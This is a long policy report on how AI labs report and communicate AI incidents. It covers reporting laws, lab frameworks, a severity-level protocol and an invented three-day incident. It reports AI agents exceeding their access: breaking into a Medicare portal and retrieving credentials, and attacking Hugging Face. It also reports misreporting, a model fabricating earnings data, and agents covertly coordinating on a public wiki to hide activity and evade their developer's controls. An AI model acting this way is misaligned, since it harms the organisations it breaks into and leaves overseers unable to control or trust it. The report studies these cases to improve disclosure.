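Soghoian, who writes about privacy and cybersecurity, criticised the people best able to explain the news for not saying more. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published only one short statement, late on 3 December, and did not link to it from its home page. Academic cryptographers said little about the private findings. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke.

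That left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. It has a conflict of interest, since an agency that breaks codes may want some weaknesses to stay unknown. Soghoian asked whether the NSA had already known about these weaknesses, but acknowledged that only people with access to classified information could answer. Nobody outside filled the role Harold Denton had at Three Mile Island, where he could examine the evidence himself and explain it to people who trusted him.

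Soghoian worried most about a rushed upgrade. Organisations that do not know which systems are at risk may try to replace everything at once, which costs more and can take important services offline. A hospital could put patients in more danger by hurriedly changing its records software than by waiting six months to do it properly.

The officials' silence had also become less useful by 4 December, because an attacker who read the blogs already had a probable target, the 256-bit elliptic curves. A hospital's IT manager could read the same blogs but could not get an official to confirm that this was the system to replace first. If the bloggers' guesses were wrong, though, the silence still protected the real target.

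Soghoian's criticism is less fair to experts who had not seen the findings and so had nothing to explain. But much of what confused people was not secret. NIST or the NSA could have said on 2 December, without revealing any mathematics, that there were two separate discoveries, that the undisclosed one did not affect the post-quantum standards, and that stolen messages made the matter urgent for classified networks.

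### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement (Anthropic, 2026) about 71 hours after the NSA's notice began to circulate. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were the discoveries the government had meant. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

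The statement corrected the worst misunderstanding, that there was only one discovery, and removed the main reason for doubting the new standards. The White House shared it together with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so the government and the labs were finally giving the same account. Caputo and colleagues saw this as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier "chaotic rollout".

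The labs also gave outsiders a rough idea of how seriously they took the problem by speeding up the switch of their own systems. They now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, with critical systems done sooner. The new schedule may be more informative than the phrase "no immediate threat", since few companies would bring forward such an expensive job by years for a remote danger. It could also alarm readers who had just been told not to worry.

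The statement left four important questions open:

- Which algorithms were affected?
- How much computing power would an attack need?
- When did the labs make their discoveries?
- How long did organisations have before the weaknesses became dangerous?

The labs had restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They had a plausible security reason to withhold the dates, which could help rivals judge how capable the models were. But without them, outsiders cannot check the labs' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly. In the Australian case, documents released to parliament eventually made such a check possible.

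The labs also defended their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The Rupture Brief pointed out that the labs were using this argument to support findings that outsiders could not examine. Cryptographers trust a system after many independent people have tried to break it, but only a few people could test the labs' claims.

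Newsroom America said Reuters had reported on Sunday that the NSA was considering limits on how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google research cryptography. In *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, Vegter (2026) was more worried by the NSA's push for control than by the weaknesses.

MIT Technology Review treated the episode as a test of how well the AI industry and the government communicate when AI threatens technology that people depend on. It concluded that the public seemed to be getting worse at telling alarming breakthroughs from harmless ones, according to Newsroom America's summary. Two weeks of rumours are weak evidence of a trend, and these discoveries were unusually hard to tell apart because the harmless one came with four papers and an expert review, while the more serious one had almost no details.

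The plainest reassurance for the public came from an American official whom Caputo and colleagues quoted without naming: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." Nobody added that most people could let their bank and phone maker handle the switch, and should install updates when they arrived. As in Hawaii, some people were frightened, but there is no good evidence of mass panic.

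## Who must be told of an AI incident, and how fast

Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the encryption weaknesses before telling the public, but the main laws on AI incidents probably did not require them to tell anyone. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union (EU) wrote these laws mostly with deaths, very large losses and attacks on infrastructure in mind. Most of the known incidents of 2026 did less damage or a different kind of damage.

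### The legal duties

New York's law does not apply until 1 January 2027. The other three sets of rules in the table already applied in December 2026.

| Rule | What must be reported | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Is the public told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No, but the governor and legislature get anonymised yearly figures from 2027 |
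| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | No, but state leaders get anonymised yearly figures from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
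| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; other serious harm | Companies that have signed the code | The same | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, after the company learns its model was involved | No |

Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

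The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
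3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

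These are high thresholds. If a thief copied a lab's most capable model, neither state would require the lab to report the theft unless someone was hurt. A company that had signed the EU code would have to report it within five days.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI spent every two days in October searching its records for incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, though DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's fines as starting at $1 million. In both states, the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. DWT also warns that the Trump administration may challenge both laws because it wants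 a single national standard.

The EU rules cover more models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

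The code is voluntary and gives companies one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a company leave gaps in its first report if it records what it does not yet know. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

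Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidelines. Its deadlines range from two to 15 days, and the law firm Freshfields notes that a company may send an incomplete report first. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

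All the deadlines in the table depend on what the company knows. OpenAI had records of its agent's access to the Medicare portal for up to 54 days before its security team noticed, and no deadline would have started during that time. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and research papers. New York's "reasonable belief" test should also make it harder for a company to delay by saying it is still investigating.

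### What companies have promised

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found no serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, said it had an emergency plan with a named commander, staff on duty around the clock and 24-hour contacts at government agencies. Chinese law also requires companies to report illegal AI-generated content to the authorities, though that rule is not aimed at catastrophic failures.

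OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff investigate a possible incident and then consider whether any law requires a report, or whether other outreach is "advisable". OpenAI is therefore the first to judge whether its own incident is reportable, as companies generally are under such laws.

After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

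The six reports give an idea of what qualifies. In one case, models used an internal software repository as a message board. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works:

- Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it.
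- If the case is ready to disclose, OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- A larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties.
- Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case, but are overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. However, incidents that affect outsiders will usually take the longest to become public. The delay gives victims time to fix flaws, but is safe only if OpenAI tells them privately much sooner.

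OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, for telling other organisations about flaws in their software. The preferred methods include emailing the vendor's security address, which may explain why OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in to an inbox for tip-offs.

Labs also share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about flaws in AI models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but does not describe any. The Forum was still exploring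 how to include governments.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and the steps announced so far concern companies' internal controls. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor with access to a lab's records might be able to check when the lab discovered an incident, which other outsiders usually cannot do.

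### The wiki: a report due in June, or never

Some OpenAI employees probably knew by about 22 June that the company's agents were using a German wiki to exchange messages. Only the fourth part of California's definition of an incident, on deceiving the developer, might apply, because the agents shared ways of hiding their activity and were apparently not in a test designed to provoke deception.

It is unclear whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have argued in June that agents swapping answers on a wiki were nowhere near causing 50 deaths. That argument looked weaker after OpenAI's agents worked together to attack a real company in July. If the definition applied, OpenAI's report was due by 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force, the deadline would have been 25 June.

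The EU code is no clearer. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, but The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the code. It also noted that the wiki activity didn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. Anyone was allowed to edit the site, so posting there was hardly a cybersecurity breach. If the agents also tried to tamper with the site itself, as one expert claimed, OpenAI might have had to report a serious breach by 27 June.

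OpenAI's September framework covers this sort of behaviour much better. Under its faster tracks, OpenAI would have aimed to tell the public by 30 June or about 8 July, roughly two months before Reuters reported it. But OpenAI might have put the case on the slower track because the wiki belonged to someone else.

### The Medicare portal: a report to Brussels

California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of the Medicare access. Nobody was hurt, the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A cyberattack by an AI agent does not by itself meet the law's definition of a reportable incident.

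The EU code fits this case better because it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies must report within five days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, so a report would have been due no later than 17 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 24 days after that deadline.

There are three reasons for doubt. First, the portal held non-sensitive statistics, so OpenAI might not have considered the breach serious, at least before it found that the agent had retrieved login credentials. Second, the breach happened in Australia, and the EU defines systemic risk partly by its effect on the European market. Third, the agent used an internal model. The European Commission counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, but it is less clear how the duty applies to a model the company has never sold in Europe. OpenAI applies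 its own governance framework to internal models only in some cases.

Even a report filed on time would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. The code does not list Services Australia, which had to fix the flaw, as a recipient.

### The encryption findings: no incident to report

None of the laws clearly covered the encryption weaknesses. The labs' models found them during testing, and nobody is known to have used them in an attack. The fall in bitcoin's price cost its owners far more than $1 billion, but California's definition of a catastrophic risk also requires a model to have done something like carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. The findings do not fit the EU code's list of harms either.

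Another rule in SB 53 comes closer to applying. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. A lab might have mentioned its findings in this summary. But a model that helps researchers find a mathematical weakness has not evaded control or attacked anyone, so a lab could also have decided that the rule did not apply.

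The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the closest match for this case, because it covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive cyber capabilities. But it is voluntary and only covers sharing between companies. OpenAI's misalignment framework does not fit, because the models seem to have done what the researchers wanted. The company's policy on telling vendors about flaws doesn't fit well either, since thousands of organisations may use an encryption algorithm and no single vendor can fix it for all of them.

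The labs told the government even though the law didn't require them to. They had a strong reason, since replacing the affected cryptography was too big a job for them alone.

### A proposal for notice within 24 hours

One way to close these gaps is to require reports of events that weaken the case for a model's safety, even if they caused no harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system with three phases.

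In the first, before a company releases a frontier AI system, it writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the company might claim that the system cannot help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit software flaws. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person later used the system to exploit a flaw, even in a harmless experiment, the company would have an incident to report.

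In the second phase, the company must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency can then coordinate an emergency response. In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the AI system, and can require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

Ortega bases the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover some near misses. The comparison is reasonable, but those industries have had decades to learn which near misses matter. AI companies would also write the claims themselves, so a company that made vague claims would have fewer incidents to report, unless the agency could reject a weak case.

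The proposal covers only systems released to the public, so as written it would probably have missed all three events. The Medicare agent used an internal model, the labs found the encryption weaknesses with unreleased models, and the wiki agents seem to have been in training or testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too. With that change, all three events could have qualified if the companies had made claims about unauthorised communication, break-ins and the discovery of serious security weaknesses.

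### Would an agency drown in reports?

The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad definitions of incidents for two reasons. An agency that receives too many reports may overlook the few that need action. Companies may also share less with one another if telling a competitor about a near miss could create a legal duty to report it. The Forum would have companies share near misses through voluntary channels.

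To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose labs have 200 incidents a year, four of them serious. The agency screens every report and investigates those it flags, which include 90 per cent of the serious incidents and 10 per cent of the minor ones. If labs must report everything, the agency investigates about 23 incidents and finds three or four of the serious ones. If a narrower rule produces only ten reports, including two of serious incidents, the agency investigates two or three and finds about two serious ones. The broad rule finds twice as many serious incidents but requires about nine times as many investigations.

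The answer therefore depends largely on how many investigators the agency has, and the Forum is right that a duty to report does not give it the capacity to respond. When the EU code was published in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

The Forum's concern about voluntary sharing is plausible, but its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules. The events of 2026 also weigh against letting companies decide whether to report near misses. The wiki agents' behavior was an early sign that OpenAI's systems could work together to evade its controls, and the public learned of it months later from outside researchers. Legislators could require fast reports only for serious incidents and a monthly list of near misses. They could also rule that information companies share with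 one another does not count as evidence of a violation.

The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must explain the cause of an incident. That objection is weaker when the first notice can be incomplete. Both American states let companies amend their reports, and the EU code does not require a root-cause analysis in the first report.

### Who has no right to be told

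The laws in the table give the public no right to see an incident report. California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests because details could endanger people or help attackers. A lab can therefore stay silent in public about an incident it has reported, but both states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

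Foreign governments have no right to the reports either. California officials may share them with the federal government, the governor, the legislature or state agencies, but do not have to. Britain's cyber security centre learned about the encryption discovery because the NSA chose to brief it. A country with weaker ties to the United States might have learned of it later.

Members of the public can also report incidents to officials. In California, the wiki's moderator could have reported the agents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell federal authorities or the state's attorney general about a serious danger. This could help officials learn about an incident that a lab had decided not to report.

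The most surprising omission is that none of these rules requires a lab to directly tell the organisations its agent has harmed. Other laws may require this, especially if someone has taken personal data, but the Medicare agent is not known to have read any patient's records. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without contacting Services Australia.

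## A communication protocol for an AI lab

Under the main AI laws, a lab mostly decides for itself whether and how to contact an organisation that one of its agents has harmed. After the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued for better rules on sharing information about such incidents. Without waiting for those rules, a lab can settle in advance who decides to give notice, whom they call, what they say and how they correct mistakes. Most of this takes little work to prepare, but people are unlikely to improvise it well during an emergency at night.

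### When to give notice

At first, staff will usually have only a suspicion, such as an odd entry in a log. Let p be the chance that the incident is real, L the loss that a notice would avoid if it is, and C the cost of a notice that turns out to be false. On average, giving notice is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C/(L + C). If L is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A lab that waits until it is fairly sure will therefore wait much too long.

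Nobody can measure L in the middle of the night, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C. If the ratio is 10 instead of 20, the threshold is 9 per cent, and if it is 40, the threshold is 2 per cent, both far below certainty.

More often, the lab must choose between giving notice now and checking first. L is then only the loss that builds up during the check. Suppose the victim of a real intrusion loses 2 units an hour. If a check takes one hour, L is 2 and the threshold is 33 per cent, so a lab that sees a 10 per cent chance of a real incident should check first. If the check takes ten hours, L is 20 and the lab should ring straight away.

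Private notice should have a lower threshold than a public alert, mainly because a false one does less damage. If a lab wrongly tells a company that an agent may have entered its server, an engineer loses a few hours and the lab can withdraw the warning by phone. A false public alert can frighten thousands of people, prompt hasty repairs and make people less likely to believe the next alert. A public alert may also achieve less, because the company has often shut the intruder out by then. If a public alert would avoid a further loss of only 5, and a false one would cause a loss of 5, the threshold is 50 per cent.

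But if only the public can act, for example because millions of people need to install an update, L might be 200 and C 10. The threshold for a public alert would then return to about 5 per cent.

Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If a lab sends 100 notices, each with exactly a 5 per cent chance of being right, about 95 will be false, and a security team that has received a dozen of them may stop answering its calls. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up undetected. A lab should therefore count lost credibility as part of C. It can also be open about the odds, since a caller who says "this is probably nothing, but please check one server tonight" loses little credibility if the alarm is false.

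### Severity levels and their triggers

Staff on a night shift can't estimate L and C for every odd log entry, so they need levels that they can assign in a minute or two. A lab could use four:

| Level | Trigger | Whom the lab tells | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model breaks its instructions inside the lab's own systems | The incident team, which keeps a log | The next working day |
| 2 | A model leaves its test environment, hides its actions or gets around monitoring | Senior leaders and a government contact | Within 24 hours |
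| 3 | There are signs that a model has entered or changed someone else's system | That organisation, then the government contact | Within an hour |
| 4 | Harm is spreading, someone has stolen a model's weights, or a model has found a weakness in something many people rely on | National authorities and anyone who can limit the harm; the public, if people can protect themselves | Within an hour |

Staff can observe each of these triggers, and most do not require proof of harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. Five incidents led to full escalation and two to a lesser alert. The criteria screened out the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

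Gomez and colleagues concluded that rules that require confirmed harm miss cases where the developer can see the cause but not the effect, such as when a lab knows that someone has stolen a model but not what the thief is doing with it. Their own criteria require immediate escalation if someone steals a model's weights, if the developer loses control, or if a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The idea comes from international health rules, which require notification of even one case of smallpox.

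They also assess incidents with the same cause together. A single non-consensual deepfake image from the chatbot Grok might have seemed only moderately serious, but at its peak Grok produced about 6,700 an hour. A lab could move a level 1 event to level 2 if it has happened before. This rule might have brought the agents' message boards to the attention of OpenAI's leaders in the spring of 2026.

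The researchers were testing criteria they had written themselves. No set of triggers will suit every harm. Damage to users' mental health, for example, can build up for months with no clear start, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

Sorting incidents into levels can also cause silence, as it seems to have done with the German wiki. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, so its staff need a rule for events that could belong to either. A sensible rule is to start doubtful cases at the higher level. Anyone on shift may raise the level, but only the incident lead may lower it, and the lead must write down why.

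### Who may ring, and whom

The person leading the shift should be able to stop an agent, save its records and ring the affected organisation without anyone's approval. On September 11, the military's only advance notice came from controllers who rang it directly. The lab's leaders should hear about the call at the same time but not be able to forbid it.

Two people should have to approve a public alert, because one tired employee may be wrong, as the officer in Hawaii was. Two deputies should be on call in case the approvers do not answer. One person can approve a private warning to one company, since the lab can easily withdraw it.

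The lab should keep at least two named contacts at each government agency and major company it deals with, and test their numbers every month. A notice counts as delivered only when a contact repeats back which system is affected and what to do about it. If nobody has confirmed the notice this way within 15 minutes, the lab calls the next number. If each contact answers four calls in five, two contacts give a 96 per cent chance of reaching somebody. This assumes that missed calls are independent, which may not be true if the contacts share a switchboard.

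When OpenAI reports flaws in other companies' software, it generally follows the recipient's own procedure but reserves the right to choose another. Its staff could therefore phone the recipient under the existing policy. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends more emergency channels between AI companies and governments, because private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail.

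No lab can keep tested phone numbers for everyone its agents might reach. Many of the organisations that OpenAI contacted in 2026 may never have expected to hear from an AI company. When a lab has no contact at an organisation, it can ring the main switchboard, email the security address and ask the national cyber security agency to help find the right person.

The incident team also needs a backup channel that does not depend on the lab's own network, because an agent inside that network might be able to read or block the team's messages. Phones and accounts from a separate provider would be enough. However, people tend to forget how to use a system they never need, and investigators may later find that its messages are missing from the official record. Holding a routine meeting on the backup channel each month would help people remember how to use it, and archiving its messages automatically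 would help keep the record complete.

### Who should speak

A lab needs one spokesperson during an incident, and that person should work beside the engineers, as Denton did at Three Mile Island. Background briefings by engineers would let reporters check what the spokesperson tells them. The spokesperson also needs a deputy, because nobody can do the job for three days without sleep.

The chief executive is probably the wrong spokesperson. In September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

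Government officials are not an easy substitute. AP-NORC (2026) found that 44 per cent of American adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies that summer. From 2024 to 2026, the share rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. A Republican replaced a Democrat as president in between, so many people's trust seems to depend on which party is in power.

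People trust independent researchers more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies ranked highest, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, as did 35 per cent of those who had never used AI.

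Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar ranking. It subtracts the share of Americans who say a group cannot be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who say it can. The scores were −28 for the federal government, −22 for news organisations, −14 for AI companies and −3 for schools and universities. This is weaker evidence on who should speak, because trusting a group to use AI responsibly is different from trusting it to tell the truth about an accident.

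These results favour dividing the communication among several speakers. The lab's spokesperson should explain what its systems did, because at first only the lab will know. An independent researcher with access to the logs should say whether the evidence supports that account. The affected organisation and a technical agency should advise the public, and a career official, not a politician, should speak for the agency. Chatham House would give such a role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, partly because the public has little trust in the technology industry.

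Local broadcasters could carry the advice. In November 2025, 51 per cent of Americans trusted information from local television and 31 per cent trusted information from the government, according to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*.

All of these surveys are American, and none asked about an emergency. People may also stop trusting a researcher who seems to work for the lab. The lab and the researcher should therefore agree in advance that the researcher can see all the relevant records and publish without the lab's approval. The groups that reviewed the Hugging Face attack worked under narrower terms.

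### Statements, updates and corrections

Anyone can now fake a company's press release or an executive's voice. A lab should publish its statements at one web address announced in advance, and give officials a number they can call to confirm them. It should also add a digital signature, a code that lets readers check who issued a statement. If the incident concerns a weakness in encryption, the signature may be unreliable, so a government agency should post the same text on its own site. Few members of the public will check a signature, but journalists and officials can, and many people will get the news from them.

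Each statement should give the time of the next one, so that people know when to look again. The lab should keep to that time even if it has nothing new to report. A fixed schedule can tempt a spokesperson to fill an update with guesses, but using the same four headings every time (what is known, what is unknown, what to do and when the next update will come) makes it easier to say that nothing has changed.

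The team should draft two corrections with every warning, one in case the warning is false and one in case the incident is worse than it seemed. Hawaii's agency had no correction ready in 2018. A correction should go to everyone who received the original message, through the same channels, so the lab has to keep a list of recipients. A ready-made all-clear is risky because people who badly want an incident to be over may send it too soon. The affected organisation should agree before the lab sends it.

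### What the lab's own chatbot says

During an incident, many people will ask the lab's chatbot about it. The share of American adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6 to 11 per cent between 2024 and 2026, AP-NORC found. In a survey reported by Government Technology, 37 per cent of people trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, slightly more than trusted the government. But in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

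The lab should therefore have its chatbot show the latest public notice word for word, with its publication time and links to the affected organisation, a government agency and independent news reports. It should not let the chatbot guess at causes. If the chatbot runs on the model that misbehaved, the lab should replace the chatbot's answers about the incident with fixed text written by a person, because the model's account of what it did may be false.

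A lab could abuse this arrangement by using its very popular chatbot to spread its own version of a scandal. It can reduce this risk by publishing the instructions it gives the chatbot, and by letting the chatbot summarise critical reporting about the lab as readily as about any other company. Researchers do not seem to have tested how chatbots answer questions about their own makers' failures, so there is little evidence on how even-handed they are.

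### An invented incident over three days

Suppose an agent belonging to Larkfield, an invented lab, breaks into the systems of Ostrey, an invented company that manages bookings for 60 clinics.

| Time | What Larkfield knows | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 1:40 a.m. | An agent is contacting an outside server for no clear reason | The shift leader stops the agent at 1:45 and saves its records |
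| 2:00 a.m. | The server belongs to Ostrey, and one in ten alerts like this has been real | The shift leader sets the incident at level 3 |
| 2:10 a.m. | Ostrey's first contact does not answer | The shift leader rings the second, who answers at 2:20 and repeats back which logins to cancel |
| 2:40 a.m. | Nothing new | The shift leader rings the national cyber security centre and notes who answered |
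| 4:30 a.m. | Ostrey has found the break-in in its own records | Staff wake the spokesperson and send the logs to an independent researcher |
| 7:00 a.m. | Ostrey is ringing the clinics | Two people approve the public notice, and Ostrey checks the advice in it |
| 7:30 a.m. | It is still unclear whether the agent saw patients' details | Larkfield publishes the notice, and its chatbot starts to show it |
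| 11:00 a.m. | A popular post offers the clinics' records for sale | Larkfield asks Ostrey to check the sample |
| Noon | The sample does not match Ostrey's records | Both companies say so, and add that their checks continue |
| 5:00 p.m. | The agent opened the timetables of three clinics | Larkfield publishes the update it promised |
| Wednesday, 9:00 a.m. | Nothing new | Larkfield says so |
| 2:00 p.m. | The agent also used a login at a pharmacy chain | The shift leader rings the chain, which confirms receipt at 2:15 |
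| 3:30 p.m. | The chain has cancelled the login | Larkfield publishes a correction: two companies, not one |
| Thursday, 10:00 a.m. | The researcher has found no sign that the agent opened patients' details, but an hour of records is missing | The researcher publishes this without asking Larkfield |
| 5:00 p.m. | The cause is still uncertain | Larkfield moves to weekly updates and gives a date for its full report |
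| Midnight | Nothing new | Larkfield has sent the authorities a written account that lists the open questions |

This is the notice that Larkfield publishes at 7:30 on Tuesday morning:

> **Larkfield, Tuesday 7:30 a.m.** During a test, one of our AI agents broke into a booking system that Ostrey runs for 60 clinics. We stopped it at 1:45 a.m. and have told Ostrey and the national cyber security centre. We do not yet know whether the agent saw or changed patients' details, or entered any other company's systems. If you have an appointment at one of these clinics, please go as planned. If a message says that your appointment has moved, ring the clinic to check. You do not need to do anything else for now. We will post our next update here at 5 p.m. today, even if we have nothing new to say.

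At 2 a.m. the chance of a real incident was 10 per cent. For the call to Ostrey, L was 20 and C was 1, so pL was 2 and (1 − p)C was 0.9, and the shift leader was right to ring. Larkfield's staff would have needed about ten hours to find out from their own records whether the incident was real, whereas Ostrey did it in two. A public alert would have been a mistake then, because L and C were both 5, which made pL 0.5 and (1 − p)C 4.5.

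If Ostrey had found nothing at 4:30, Larkfield would have withdrawn the warning with two phone calls. Some engineers would have lost a night's sleep, but no patient would have heard about the warning.

The notice starts with what the agent did, unlike OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. Larkfield also says that other companies might be involved, so Wednesday's correction does not contradict anything it said on Tuesday. Larkfield may lose some trust by admitting that it does not know whether the agent opened patients' details, since experiments suggest that stating uncertainty in words reduces trust. But a confident denial would have been worse if the researcher had then found that the agent had opened them.

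Ostrey had cancelled the logins before Larkfield publicly named the company. If the logins had still worked, Larkfield should have left out Ostrey's name or waited until Ostrey had cancelled them.

### Lawyers, share prices and reputation

The lab's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, because plaintiffs could quote an early statement in court. That is good advice about cause and fault, which a first notice doesn't need to discuss, but the lab should still tell a victim which logins to cancel. Lawyers can approve the templates beforehand, and during an incident they can have a fixed time, perhaps 20 minutes, to object in writing to a particular sentence. If the harm is continuing, the shift leader should phone the victim without waiting for the lawyers.

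OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment allows more delay, because security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can postpone the release of an incident's details, as Fried and Sabin report. This exception is reasonable in principle, and a lab could keep its use from expanding by publishing the reason for each delay and the date it will reconsider.

News of an incident can also move markets, as the fall in bitcoin's price showed. Anyone who hears early could profit, including the lab's staff, officials and employees of the affected company. The lab should keep a list of everyone it has told, forbid its staff to trade on the news, and publish to everyone at once instead of briefing favoured investors or reporters. An affected company may have its own duty to inform shareholders, so it needs the facts quickly. Some advisers will want to delay a public statement until the stock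 market closes. A delay of a few hours may be acceptable, but only if people don't need to do anything to protect themselves.

Reputation is harder to deal with because it can distort the estimates themselves. Suppose Larkfield's staff add 10 to C because a false notice would embarrass the company. C is then 11, and the threshold rises from about 5 to 35 per cent. If they also ignore nine-tenths of the loss because it falls on Ostrey, L drops to 2 and the threshold reaches 85 per cent. This can happen without anyone lying, if staff simply feel that it is too early to worry anyone.

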